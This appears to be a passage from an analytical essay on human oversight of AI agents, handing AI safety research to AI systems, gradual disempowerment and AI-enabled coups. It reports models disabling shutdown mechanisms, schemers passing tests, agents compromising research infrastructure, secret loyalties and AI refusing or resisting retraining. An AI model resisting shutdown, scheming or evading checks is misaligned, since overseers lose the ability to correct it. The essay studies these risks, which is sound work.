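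Automatic triggers can shorten the wait, as the five-second pause in the futures market did. They suit problems defined in advance, such as exceeding a spending limit or connecting to a forbidden address. People still have to set the triggers and decide when it is safe to restart. A company also needs someone who can do the agent's work in the meantime, or it will hesitate to stop an agent it depends on.

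Careless checking may also make agents less corrigible. In the off-switch game, the robot gains by waiting because it learns from the human's decision. If the reviewer approves everything, the robot learns nothing by asking, so it does better not to ask if asking has any downside. Developers who train agents on such approvals could teach them that pausing for a person wastes time.

Developers need to test corrigibility, because a model that accepts correction in conversation may not accept it during a task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several leading models of that year sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, up to 97% of the time in one setup. Newer models may behave differently, but developers can find out only by trying to stop them.

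### Whether better control leads to more delegation

Human checks affect how well control methods work, and better control methods may lead people to drop human checks. Suppose a company delegates 1,000 tasks a month to AI agents, each with an expected harm of $1. If a new safeguard halves the expected harm per task and the company responds by delegating 3,000 tasks a month, total expected harm rises from $1,000 to $1,500 a month.

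If the number of tasks is proportional to h^(−ε), where h is the harm per task and ε measures how strongly delegation responds to safety, total harm is proportional to h^(1 − ε). A safeguard that lowers h therefore reduces total harm only if ε is below 1. In the example, ε is about 1.58, so the safeguard increases total harm.

Economists have long argued about this effect, which they call *risk compensation*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars had led Americans to drive more dangerously, which cancelled the expected fall in deaths. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws did reduce deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers took more risks. The effect might be stronger for delegation to AI, because a company can start thousands of extra agents in an afternoon, while there is a limit to how much more people can drive.

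The limited evidence on AI agents suggests a small response so far. Auto mode cut missed dangerous commands roughly eightfold, and code changes among its users rose 25%. If the cut caused the rise, and the new work was no riskier, ε would be about 0.1.

Companies also adjust their pace to how safe they think their systems are. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. If visible danger slows companies down, a safeguard that removes it will probably let them speed up again.

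However, the company might have delegated the extra tasks anyway, because of competition or convenience. If it would have delegated all 3,000 tasks without the safeguard, total harm would have been $3,000, and the safeguard halved it. The safeguard reduces harm if the company would have delegated more than 1,500 tasks without it, which is the original 1,000 plus more than a quarter of the 2,000 extra tasks. Many Claude Code users had switched off permission checks before auto mode existed, which suggests that people would delegate many coding tasks without a safeguard. The argument is weaker where a company or regulator allows delegation only with a safeguard, as with live databases or medical decisions.

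More total harm can also be worth accepting. The people who used to do those 2,000 tasks made mistakes too, and if their mistakes cost more than 25 cents per task, the move to agents reduced harm overall. The extra tasks also bring benefits. A company that bears all the harm has reason to delegate only tasks that are worth more than they cost, but if much of the harm falls on other people, it may delegate far more than is good overall.

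The effect is most dangerous when a safeguard prevents common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose it stops 90% of everyday mistakes but only 10% of catastrophic ones. Users see far fewer everyday mistakes, so they delegate three times as much work. Everyday mistakes still fall by 70%, but the expected number of catastrophes rises to 2.7 times what it was. Until a catastrophe happened, the company's records would show only the drop in everyday mistakes.

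## Handing AI safety research and strategy to AI systems

A leading AI company may face *exogenous risks*, which are dangers from outside its own project, such as a reckless rival that is close to building a powerful, badly aligned system. Managing these risks could take far more research and planning than the company's staff can do in time. AI systems might do the work fast enough, but not if they have to wait for people to check each step. This is the strongest argument that fewer human checks can make a catastrophe less likely.

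### How much AI research AI systems already lead

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate is rough because Claude models supplied the ratings behind it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

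About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform at any one time that month. The company screens every action before it runs. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or roughly 700 a day, which a small team could read. Having people spend one minute on every action would have taken about 100,000 full-time staff.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). But people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

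Handing research to AI systems seems to be speeding up AI development, though nobody knows exactly how much. AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which assessed the company's research that autumn, says its researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

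AI systems can also do some safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. In another test, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The first project had a clear numerical score, which much of the work that would be handed to AI systems lacks.

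### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

A programmer hands over *decisions* when she accepts whatever an agent suggests for how to organise her software. She hands over *trust* when she relies on the agent not to hide a security flaw in the code, though it could do so without her noticing.

Both kinds of handoff can also happen on a much larger scale. A government would be handing over decisions if AI systems negotiated a treaty and a committee approved it because the committee's earlier objections had always turned out to be wrong. If AI systems ran a company's data centres, guarded its networks and designed their own successors, the company would be handing over trust, because the systems could take power if they tried.

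A company could be right to trust an AI system not to deceive it and still be wrong to let it set strategy. Similarly, a chief executive who is completely honest, obeys the board and would leave if fired might still take risks the board would never have chosen. A company can also depend entirely on AI advice even if a person signs off on every decision.

Some forecasters expect AI companies to trust AI systems too early but let them make decisions too late. The systems would then have enough power to take over while people were still slowing down the work that could reduce other dangers, so the world would bear most of the risk of handoff and get few of its benefits.

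Such forecasts are hard to test because trust is a matter of degree. A company's employees could ruin it if they all conspired, yet its owners don't check each employee's work, because laws and colleagues make such a conspiracy difficult. Whether it is similarly safe to trust AI systems depends on what would make a conspiracy difficult for them.

### Why checking may become impractical

Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed case for handoff in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Full handoff means that AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, managing external risks and choosing a strategy. The essay argues that companies may end up doing this because those that check everything will fall behind those that don't, and because control methods will eventually stop working on very capable systems.

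An AI's work is easy to check when it is a program that either passes its tests or fails, but much harder when it is a strategy for responding to a rival's AI project or a new theory of alignment. A person may need to spend months or years learning the background before they can judge several years' worth of such work. Scalable oversight might shorten this time, but Redwood Research doubts that it will help enough in every field that matters.

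The amount of work adds to the problem. The essay describes a scenario in which thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system each work at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, one copy would do about four years of human work in a month.

The essay says that a rushed handoff poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better. It presents handoff as the best option for a company that has run out of time and can't get more. Even then, the AI systems would have to stay corrigible, and people would still make the long-term decisions, such as how the world should be governed.

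Handoff can also be partial. If AI systems were good at safety research but poor at strategy, people could keep choosing the strategy until later systems were better at it. This would slow the work, but the company would trust AI systems only with tasks where it has evidence that the trust is justified.

### Why use systems that are only just capable enough

Redwood Research advises handing this work to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, probably about as capable as the best human experts. Smarter systems are more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. They are also harder to oversee during training and more dangerous if someone steals or misuses them.

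If a company delays handing over safety work so it can build a stronger model first, it can end up needing an even more capable one, because each month spent building leaves less time for the work itself. Companies may still be tempted to delay, because building a stronger model under human supervision sounds less frightening than giving up control to an existing one.

One objection is that weaker systems would work too slowly. The essay replies that human preparation will take longer than anything the AI systems do afterwards, so extra speed hardly matters. Whether that is true depends on how much work the AI systems have to do. Suppose people need three months to prepare, and the remaining work would take five years at human speed. A system working 20 times faster than people would finish it in three months, and one working 500 times faster would finish in less than four days, nearly halving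 the total time. If the work would take only six months at human speed, the faster system would save about nine days. The essay's stronger reply is that the first systems can decide for themselves whether to hand over to faster ones, and can study the question for longer than people could.

A more serious problem is that there may be no AI system that is only just capable enough. Strategy and safety research offer few examples to learn from, so the work may require a system that learns from limited evidence as well as the best human experts do. But a system with that ability could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become much more capable than any human. The essay's guess is that handoff doesn't require such efficient learning. If it does, handoff becomes much less attractive.

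### What the systems must be good at

A system that writes excellent software may still be a poor choice for handoff. According to Redwood Research, it would also need to:

- do research on confusing questions that have no agreed method
- anticipate safety problems before they happen
- make strategic choices when feedback is slow or absent
- weigh evidence well, without deluding itself over long periods of work.

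The AI system would also have to apply these abilities in earnest when nobody could tell whether it had. AI companies have limited commercial reasons to develop such a system, because models are easiest to improve at tasks whose results somebody can check. Companies also have no commercial reason to remove scheming, since a scheming system looks at least as good to customers as an honest one.

Safety researchers could therefore try to improve this kind of reasoning early, while models are still too weak to scheme successfully. A company could then hand safety work over to a smaller model than it would otherwise need. But better reasoning might also help a model examine its own aims and discover that they differ from its developer's. The plan works only if the improvement mostly helps with useful work rather than scheming.

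The essay argues that AI systems would probably do well enough if their judgement were comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, four well-known figures in AI safety who disagree enormously. This is its answer to the worry that human experts disagree too much for anyone to say what good judgement would look like in an AI system. Poorer judgement might make the work take five times as long without making it fail. That is reassuring only if the company has the extra time, and the argument for handoff assumes that time is short.

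Developers could test a model's judgement in fields that people understand better than AI safety. For example, they could leave much of string theory out of its training data and see whether it makes sound progress on the subject, or have it try to reproduce a research group's unpublished work. They could also deliberately weaken the human oversight in a model's training and measure how much worse the model behaves. A steep decline would suggest that it behaves well only where people can check what it does.

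Such tests could run for perhaps a fifth as long as the real project, but they couldn't include its most dangerous steps, such as building a more powerful AI system. The essay also assumes that developers have dealt with scheming by other means, because a scheming AI would try to pass every test.

### The hope that each generation improves the next

The first AI systems to take over safety research and strategy do not need to be perfect if they make their successors better. Redwood Research uses the term *Basin of Good Deference* for the range of starting points from which this works. A system in this range is aligned and wise enough to build a successor that is more aligned and wiser, which then does the same.

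Suppose we could measure a system's faults as a single number, starting at 10. If each generation passes on half of its faults, the number falls to about 0.3 after five generations. If each generation adds 30%, it rises to about 37. The first system is equally flawed in both cases, so testing it alone may not show whether faults will decrease or increase in later generations.

The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. The essay puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks at more than 90% if they have a good start and about a month's lead over other dangers. This figure is a personal judgement, and most of the difficulty lies in getting the good start.

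Others are less confident. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood, as AI systems build their successors. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

Staying in the basin also takes effort that could have gone into making the systems more capable. The essay calls this effort a tax and says it could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capability. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI-run research went to safety, or about 14 units for every 100 spent on other research. If safety needed as much computing power as capability, its share would have to roughly quadruple. The 12% figure is conservative because Anthropic classified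 work as capability research when it served both aims equally.

### Total risk as a sum

Suppose a responsible company wants to minimise the sum of the risk of losing control of its own AI systems and the risk from outside the company (exogenous risk). It has a limited lead over the outside danger and can make three main choices.

| Choice | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | Exogenous risk, if the model works faster or better | Uses up time, and the model is more likely to scheme |
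| Test the model for longer | Loss of control | Leaves less time to use the model |
| Have people check more of its work | Loss of control | Slows the work, which raises exogenous risk |

Supporters of early handoff offer rough estimates. If a company's rival is three months from building a dangerous system, the company might need to do 25 to 125 years of research in that time, or 100 to 500 times what its staff could manage. Careful human oversight, with AI help, might make research ten times faster, which would give the company 2.5 years of research, at most a tenth of what it needs.

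Without human checks, the possible gain looks much larger. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 people might give another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock another factor of 3. The combined gain would be a factor of 1,500 to 3,000, more than enough even for 125 years of research.

But the multiplication assumes that nothing else slows the work. If 1% of the research can't go any faster, the total gain can't exceed 100-fold, however fast the AI systems are. If 5% can't, the limit is 20-fold, only twice the gain expected under careful oversight. Some experiments have to wait for computing power, and OpenAI says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. So handoff offers a large benefit only if human checks are by far the slowest part of the work.

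### How likely scheming can be before handoff is a mistake

Let s be the chance that the AI systems are schemers, and c the share of schemers that human oversight would stop. Let X be the exogenous risk if people keep checking, and Y the exogenous risk after handoff. If we assume that any schemer nobody stops causes a catastrophe, and simply add the risks, then the total is

- (1 − c)·s + X with oversight
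- s + Y after handoff.

Handoff is safer when s < (X − Y)/c, where s is the chance of scheming. Suppose handoff would cut exogenous risk from 40% (X) to 10% (Y) and oversight would stop 95% of schemers (c). Handoff is then safer only if the chance of scheming is below about 32%. At a 10% chance of scheming, total risk is 20% with handoff and 40.5% without it. At a 50% chance, it is 60% with handoff and 42.5% without it.

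The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Exogenous risk with oversight | Exogenous risk after handoff | Schemers that oversight stops | Handoff is safer if the chance of scheming is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 95% | 32% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 30% | 95% | 11% |
| 15% | 10% | 95% | 5% |

Weak oversight makes handoff look better without making it safe. In the second row, if the chance of scheming is 50%, handoff is slightly better than oversight, but the total risk is still 60%. The company would do better to improve its oversight or alignment methods than to take either option.

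The last two rows matter more in practice. A company that overestimates the outside danger, or how much its AI systems can do about it, could hand over when the true threshold is only 5% or 11%. It would then need strong evidence against scheming. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that present methods may not be able to provide that evidence.

### Grounds for trust

Supporters of handoff have proposed several ways to justify trusting AI systems whose work nobody checks. The most direct is to test whether the systems are aligned, then show that they will stay aligned for as long as the work lasts. The systems might, for example, question each other regularly and correct any drift in their aims.

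Developers could instead assume that the systems may be misaligned and have them watch one another. An unpopular dictator can stay in power for years because opponents can't coordinate without getting caught, and developers could try to put AI systems in the position of those opponents. They could give the systems different goals, restrict what they say to each other and reward those that report misconduct. Before relying on this, developers would need to have a team play the part of the plotters and see whether the plot was detected. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging, because OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents apart failed.

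A company could also have AI systems research the safety of handoff while people still controlled them. People would read samples of the logs to confirm that the systems had worked honestly. If the equivalent of several years of such research favoured handoff, a few more months of human study would be unlikely to change the conclusion. For this approach to work, people would have to be able to check the research in pieces, without understanding the whole.

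How much trust is needed also depends on the task. A company might ask AI systems to build a safe superintelligence, to build a slightly better successor, or only to advise on whether handoff is wise. If it asks only for advice, people can still reject that advice, but this works as a check only if they can tell good advice from bad.

### An early catastrophe rules out rescue

The sum leaves out the value of delay, because it counts a catastrophe next month as no worse than one next year. With more time, the rival might fail, or governments might agree to stop the race. A company that hands power to schemers now loses the chance to benefit from either event.

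Supporters can reply that a good estimate of exogenous risk already includes the chance of rescue. In principle it should, so any estimate that leaves it out needs correcting. Suppose the 40% and 10% risks in the first example left out a one-in-three chance that the rival fails or governments act. Including it lowers the risks to about 27% with oversight and 7% after handoff, and lowers the threshold for scheming from 32% to 21%.

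### Plausible but poor work

Even an AI system that isn't scheming might produce safety research that sounds convincing but is wrong. If people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, training a model on their ratings will reward the persuasive ones, as it did in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

One proposal is to train a model on how careful people change their minds when they see new evidence, rather than on their current opinions. The model could first imitate three months of a good researcher's work, then help build a model that can do six months, and so on. Each step would be small enough to test. Critics object that errors could build up across steps, and that a model able to imitate a strong researcher might already be able to scheme.

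Developers who find a warning sign of deceptive reasoning can keep it out of training and use it to choose between training methods. Training a model directly against the sign may only hide it, as Google's accidental penalty did. Using the sign to choose between methods makes this problem less severe but doesn't remove it, because a developer who tries enough methods will eventually find one that passes by accident.

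Redwood Research thinks that, on the current trajectory, slightly more of the danger comes from systems that lack the alignment, wisdom or skill for the job than from scheming. For a developer that takes great care and has months of lead time, it expects scheming to account for most of the remaining risk. The calculation leaves out the non-scheming danger. If poor judgement adds 10 percentage points to the risk after handoff, the threshold in the first example falls from 32% to 21%.

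### Plans that people check only by testing

Before full handoff, a company might let AI systems design new alignment methods and judge them by their test results. *Automation collapse* argues that this plan relies more on human judgement than it seems to. People have written the tests, so the plan is safe only if those tests would catch an unsafe result. In effect, people have written the plan and AI has filled in the details, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other human-written plan.

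An AI system doing safety research might build a trap, a situation that tempts a new model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. If the model resists, it may be trustworthy, or the trap may have been unconvincing. To rule out the second possibility, people need to explain why the AI researcher would have found a convincing trap if one existed. They may then be able to use that explanation in a simpler scheme with a weaker AI system that is easier to control.

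People can avoid this problem by checking the AI system's reasoning as well as its results. But they then have to judge new kinds of argument and experiment, which is the sort of slow, hard work that handoff was supposed to remove.

*Automation collapse* deliberately leaves out full handoff, in which people trust the AI systems to know when they are right. But its argument still applies to the decision to start a handoff. The tests that justify the first handoff take place before it, so people must be able to defend those tests themselves.

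### What company leaders might do with the systems

The sum also depends on the company being responsible. A corrigible AI system does what the people in charge of it want, and they may want something reckless. Redwood Research gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders might order the AI systems to work as fast as possible and ignore any advice to slow down. They might also train the systems not to point out how reckless the company has been.

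The company's leaders could use the AI systems to seize power. Closer checks by the company's staff may not prevent this, because the leaders could change the checks. The essay proposes systems that would answer to an official process run by people, perhaps within a government, rather than to one person. This helps only if the process can restrain the company's leaders, and an AI system that is good at strategy would be just as useful to leaders who escaped that restraint.

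### Buying time instead

If handoff is dangerous mainly because it is rushed, the obvious alternative is to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause.

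A simple rule shows what extra time is worth. Let r be the chance that handoff goes wrong if it happens now. Suppose that safety work reduces r at a rate of d per month, and that an outside catastrophe happens at a rate of b per month until handoff and never afterwards. Waiting one more month lowers the risk of handoff by about d·r and costs about b·(1 − r) in exogenous risk. The best time to hand over is when the two are equal, which gives

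r = b/(b + d)

Suppose r starts at 30% and d is 10%. Handing over at once would carry a 30% risk. If b is 2%, the company should wait about six months, until r has fallen to 17%, and the total risk is about 26%. If an agreement between rivals cuts b to 0.2%, the company should wait a little over two years, until r is about 2%, and the total risk falls to about 7%. In this example, the agreement reduces risk far more than perfect timing does without one.

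A company may also hand over sooner than is best for everyone else. If its leaders count being overtaken by a rival as a catastrophe, they might put b at 5%. Under the rule, they should then hand over as soon as r is below 33%, so they would do it immediately.

A company can slow its AI research, but a pause that covers only its strongest models may slow research less than it appears to. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to experiments with its strongest class of models by a further 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power those experiments had lost. A company that pauses alone also loses part of its lead.

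Redwood Research would also prefer more time, so the disagreement is about what to do if nobody can get it. The danger is that a company could give up on an agreement too early because it can do a handoff on its own.

### Whether handoff would slow things down

Progress might slow down once AI systems were in charge, though people often assume it would speed up. Aligned systems that understood the danger would have good reason to delay building more powerful ones, and the essay lists buying time among their main tasks. They could help to negotiate agreements or persuade governments to pass safety rules. They might also negotiate better than the people who had failed to slow the race.

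Some supporters add that AI systems could make more credible promises than people, because each side could inspect the other's code. This is doubtful for today's models, because nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from the billions of learned numbers that produce its behaviour. Even a misaligned system might avoid building a successor that didn't share its aims, but it would also have a reason to hurry, to gain power before anyone noticed.

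The handoff could also be temporary, with the AI systems returning decisions to people once the immediate danger had passed. This would require people who were still able to make those decisions. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who only approve an AI system's strategies get little practice in producing them or acting on them under pressure. A company that wanted to be able to take back control would have to keep people doing some of the work themselves, even while the AI systems did it better.

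## Human involvement as a limit on power

People could lose control of their future even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Governments, companies and armies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers who can strike have some say over their pay, and soldiers who can refuse to fire limit what a general can order. If AI systems take over this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

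### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because an institution that needs people has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

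People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so most companies have to make things people want. Pay for labour has been about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, the money will go to whoever owns them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work, but AI could do much of that work too. In one simplified model, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

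Suppose the economy grows 20-fold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100% to 10%. People would be twice as rich, but they would have little say in what the economy produces, because most of the demand would come from AI-run companies trading with each other. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If those companies also bid up the price of energy fivefold, people's doubled income would buy only 40% as much energy as before. Disempowerment becomes *absolute* when people struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy.

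Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers, and could find persuasive versions of it faster than people learn to resist them. A mild early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make some models from other companies imitate it.

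States have needed their citizens' taxes, military service and cooperation, which gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. AI could also make police and armies less dependent on people, and help them predict and stop protests early. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws that few people understood.

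These changes could reinforce one another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but weaken citizens' political influence, because they would rely on the state for money and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

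### Objections to the argument

One objection is that aligned AI systems would warn people about this and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an AI system can serve its own user well while the society around it drifts. For example, a manager's AI system might correctly advise her to replace her staff because her competitors are replacing theirs. But AI systems could also help people negotiate a rule that binds everyone, so the reply is weaker if people act while they can still enforce one.

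People might also keep their influence by owning shares and voting, although property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power. However, they live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their example shows that individuals can keep their rights after they stop working, but not that a whole population could.

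The comparison with oil states is also open to dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian, but other researchers have found that oil does hinder democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even if a state needs its citizens' taxes less. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it is only a partial test.

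*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption could fail if people who were losing their jobs voted for limits on AI, or if companies could no longer sell enough to pay for new models. Voting for limits depends on people acting before their votes lose much of their influence. The loss of sales is a less reassuring limit, because AI-run companies could become each other's customers.

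The argument identifies a real source of human influence but gives little idea of how fast that influence might weaken. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Why competition removes checks that people want

A company may drop human checks even if its managers would rather keep them. Suppose two rival companies each make $10 million a year with human checks. If only one drops its checks, it takes $4 million of business from its slower rival but loses $1 million to extra accidents, so it makes $13 million.

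| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its checks | 10 | 6 |
| Company drops its checks | 13 | 9 |

A company earns $3 million more by dropping checks, whatever its rival does. But if both companies drop them, each earns $9 million, compared with $10 million if both keep them. A fine of more than $3 million for dropping checks would remove the incentive, provided it applied to both.

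Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, worried about this kind of pressure in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expected AI-run companies to act much faster than human-run ones, even if developers had solved alignment. He proposed that AI systems should themselves require human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the action's reasons, drawbacks and benefits, so the AI system might first have to teach them the background and quiz them.

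This would be a much stronger but much slower check than clicking through prompts. Schulman expected strong pressure to get rid of it and called the idea "deeply flawed". He worried most that regulators would extend the rule to protect jobs, as he said had happened with conductors on the New York subway. A rule broad enough to stop companies from dropping their checks to stay competitive could therefore also block many of AI's benefits.

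Christian Catalini and co-authors add an economic reason in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of having a person verify the result rises. It takes longer to find out whether a longer task went well, and few experts can judge the result. Chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because users can often judge their output at a glance. For harder work, companies have an incentive to use the results without verifying them and let hidden risks build up.

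Suppose an expert charges $100 to check a report. If the report costs $900 to write, a company that skips the check can charge 10% less than a careful rival. If an AI system writes it for $1, the company can charge 99% less. The check prevents as much harm as before, but it now puts the careful company at a much larger price disadvantage.

The company may also bear only part of the harm. If the check prevents $150 of expected harm, of which $60 would fall on the company and $90 on its customers, paying $100 for it is worthwhile for society but not for the company. Making the company pay for all the harm would fix this, if anyone could trace the harm to the report. The check may also get more expensive over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would leave fewer experts to check AI systems' work.

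Competition does not always override safety measures. Airlines compete on price, but large passenger aircraft still carry two pilots because regulators require it. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026. Human checks are harder to protect when countries compete, because no regulator can make rival armies keep them.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about this danger in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, see each other's anonymous reasons and then revise. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks up to 2030, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming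 practical, cost-effective ones.

One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 5% to 10% with practical safeguards. They expected worse harm without safeguards, but they did not rate it among the five risks most likely to be catastrophic in either case.

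These figures are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. The definition also includes people feeling disempowered, and some experts had quite different harms in mind. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and society getting stuck with bad values, while another wrote about people who relied on chatbots for emotional support and then killed themselves. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The period is also short for a process that might take decades.

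Only the 127 panelists who claimed relevant expertise rated this risk, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others. The raters were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and 79% of the whole panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that gradual social changes may be harder to picture on their scale than attacks or accidents.

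The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands. They put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 18% without new safeguards (95% interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that safeguards on AI models may not solve such problems on their own, and that governments may also need competition policy and worker protections.

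### Why obedient AI systems could make coups easier

A small group that wants to seize power normally needs many people to help. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

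One person's refusal may not stop an abuse of power. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and attacked anyway. The number of people who might refuse matters more than any one refusal. If a plot needs 100 helpers and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping it, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, it succeeds 77% of the time. Real helpers influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

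Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and describe three dangers. First, a head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. Second, someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later models they help build, including ones that armies use. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

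None of these dangers requires an AI system to have aims of its own. The first and third could arise with systems that work as their owners intend, so better alignment methods could make these two dangers worse if "aligned" only means obedient. A secret loyalty is harder to detect, because the system could behave perfectly until it received an order from the person it is loyal to.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and that no small group has sole access to the strongest systems. The danger of a coup depends on how much of a government's work AI has taken over. A group that seized the capital today would still need people to run the power stations, collect taxes and police the streets. Gradual disempowerment would also remove this obstacle, even if nobody had planned a coup.

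### AI systems that refuse orders

AI systems could replace some of the lost protection if they refused illegitimate orders. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

An AI system that refuses to help with a coup could be more reliable than an army. Soldiers may give in to fear or bribes, while every copy of a model could refuse in the same way. But because the copies are alike, one flaw could make them all comply. Plotters could also split their plan into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different copy. A copy asked to reschedule some buses may have no idea that they will carry troops, whereas a soldier outside parliament can see what is happening.

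AI systems will refuse to help with a coup only if they value legitimate government more than obedience and recognise when someone is threatening it. They also need to be right nearly all the time. If an AI system wrongly refuses only one legitimate order in 10,000, and one order in 10 million is part of a coup, it will refuse about 1,000 legitimate orders for each one it should refuse. Sending refused orders to a court or an independent inspector would make these mistakes less harmful and add a human check that the person giving the order doesn't control.

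This kind of judgement conflicts with corrigibility. A leader whose AI system refuses an order can have it retrained to obey. If the system accepts the retraining, its refusal only delays the leader. Resisting might stop a coup, but it could also prevent the developers from correcting a mistake. A system that wrongly believes its developers are plotting a coup would have the same reason to resist as one whose belief is correct.

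In Anthropic's constitution, Claude's role as a conscientious objector is meant to avoid this conflict. Claude can refuse to take part, but should not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. How much protection this gives depends on who can retrain the model. If retraining needs the agreement of several people who answer to different institutions, a would-be dictator again has to persuade people who can refuse.

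### The moral case for handoff

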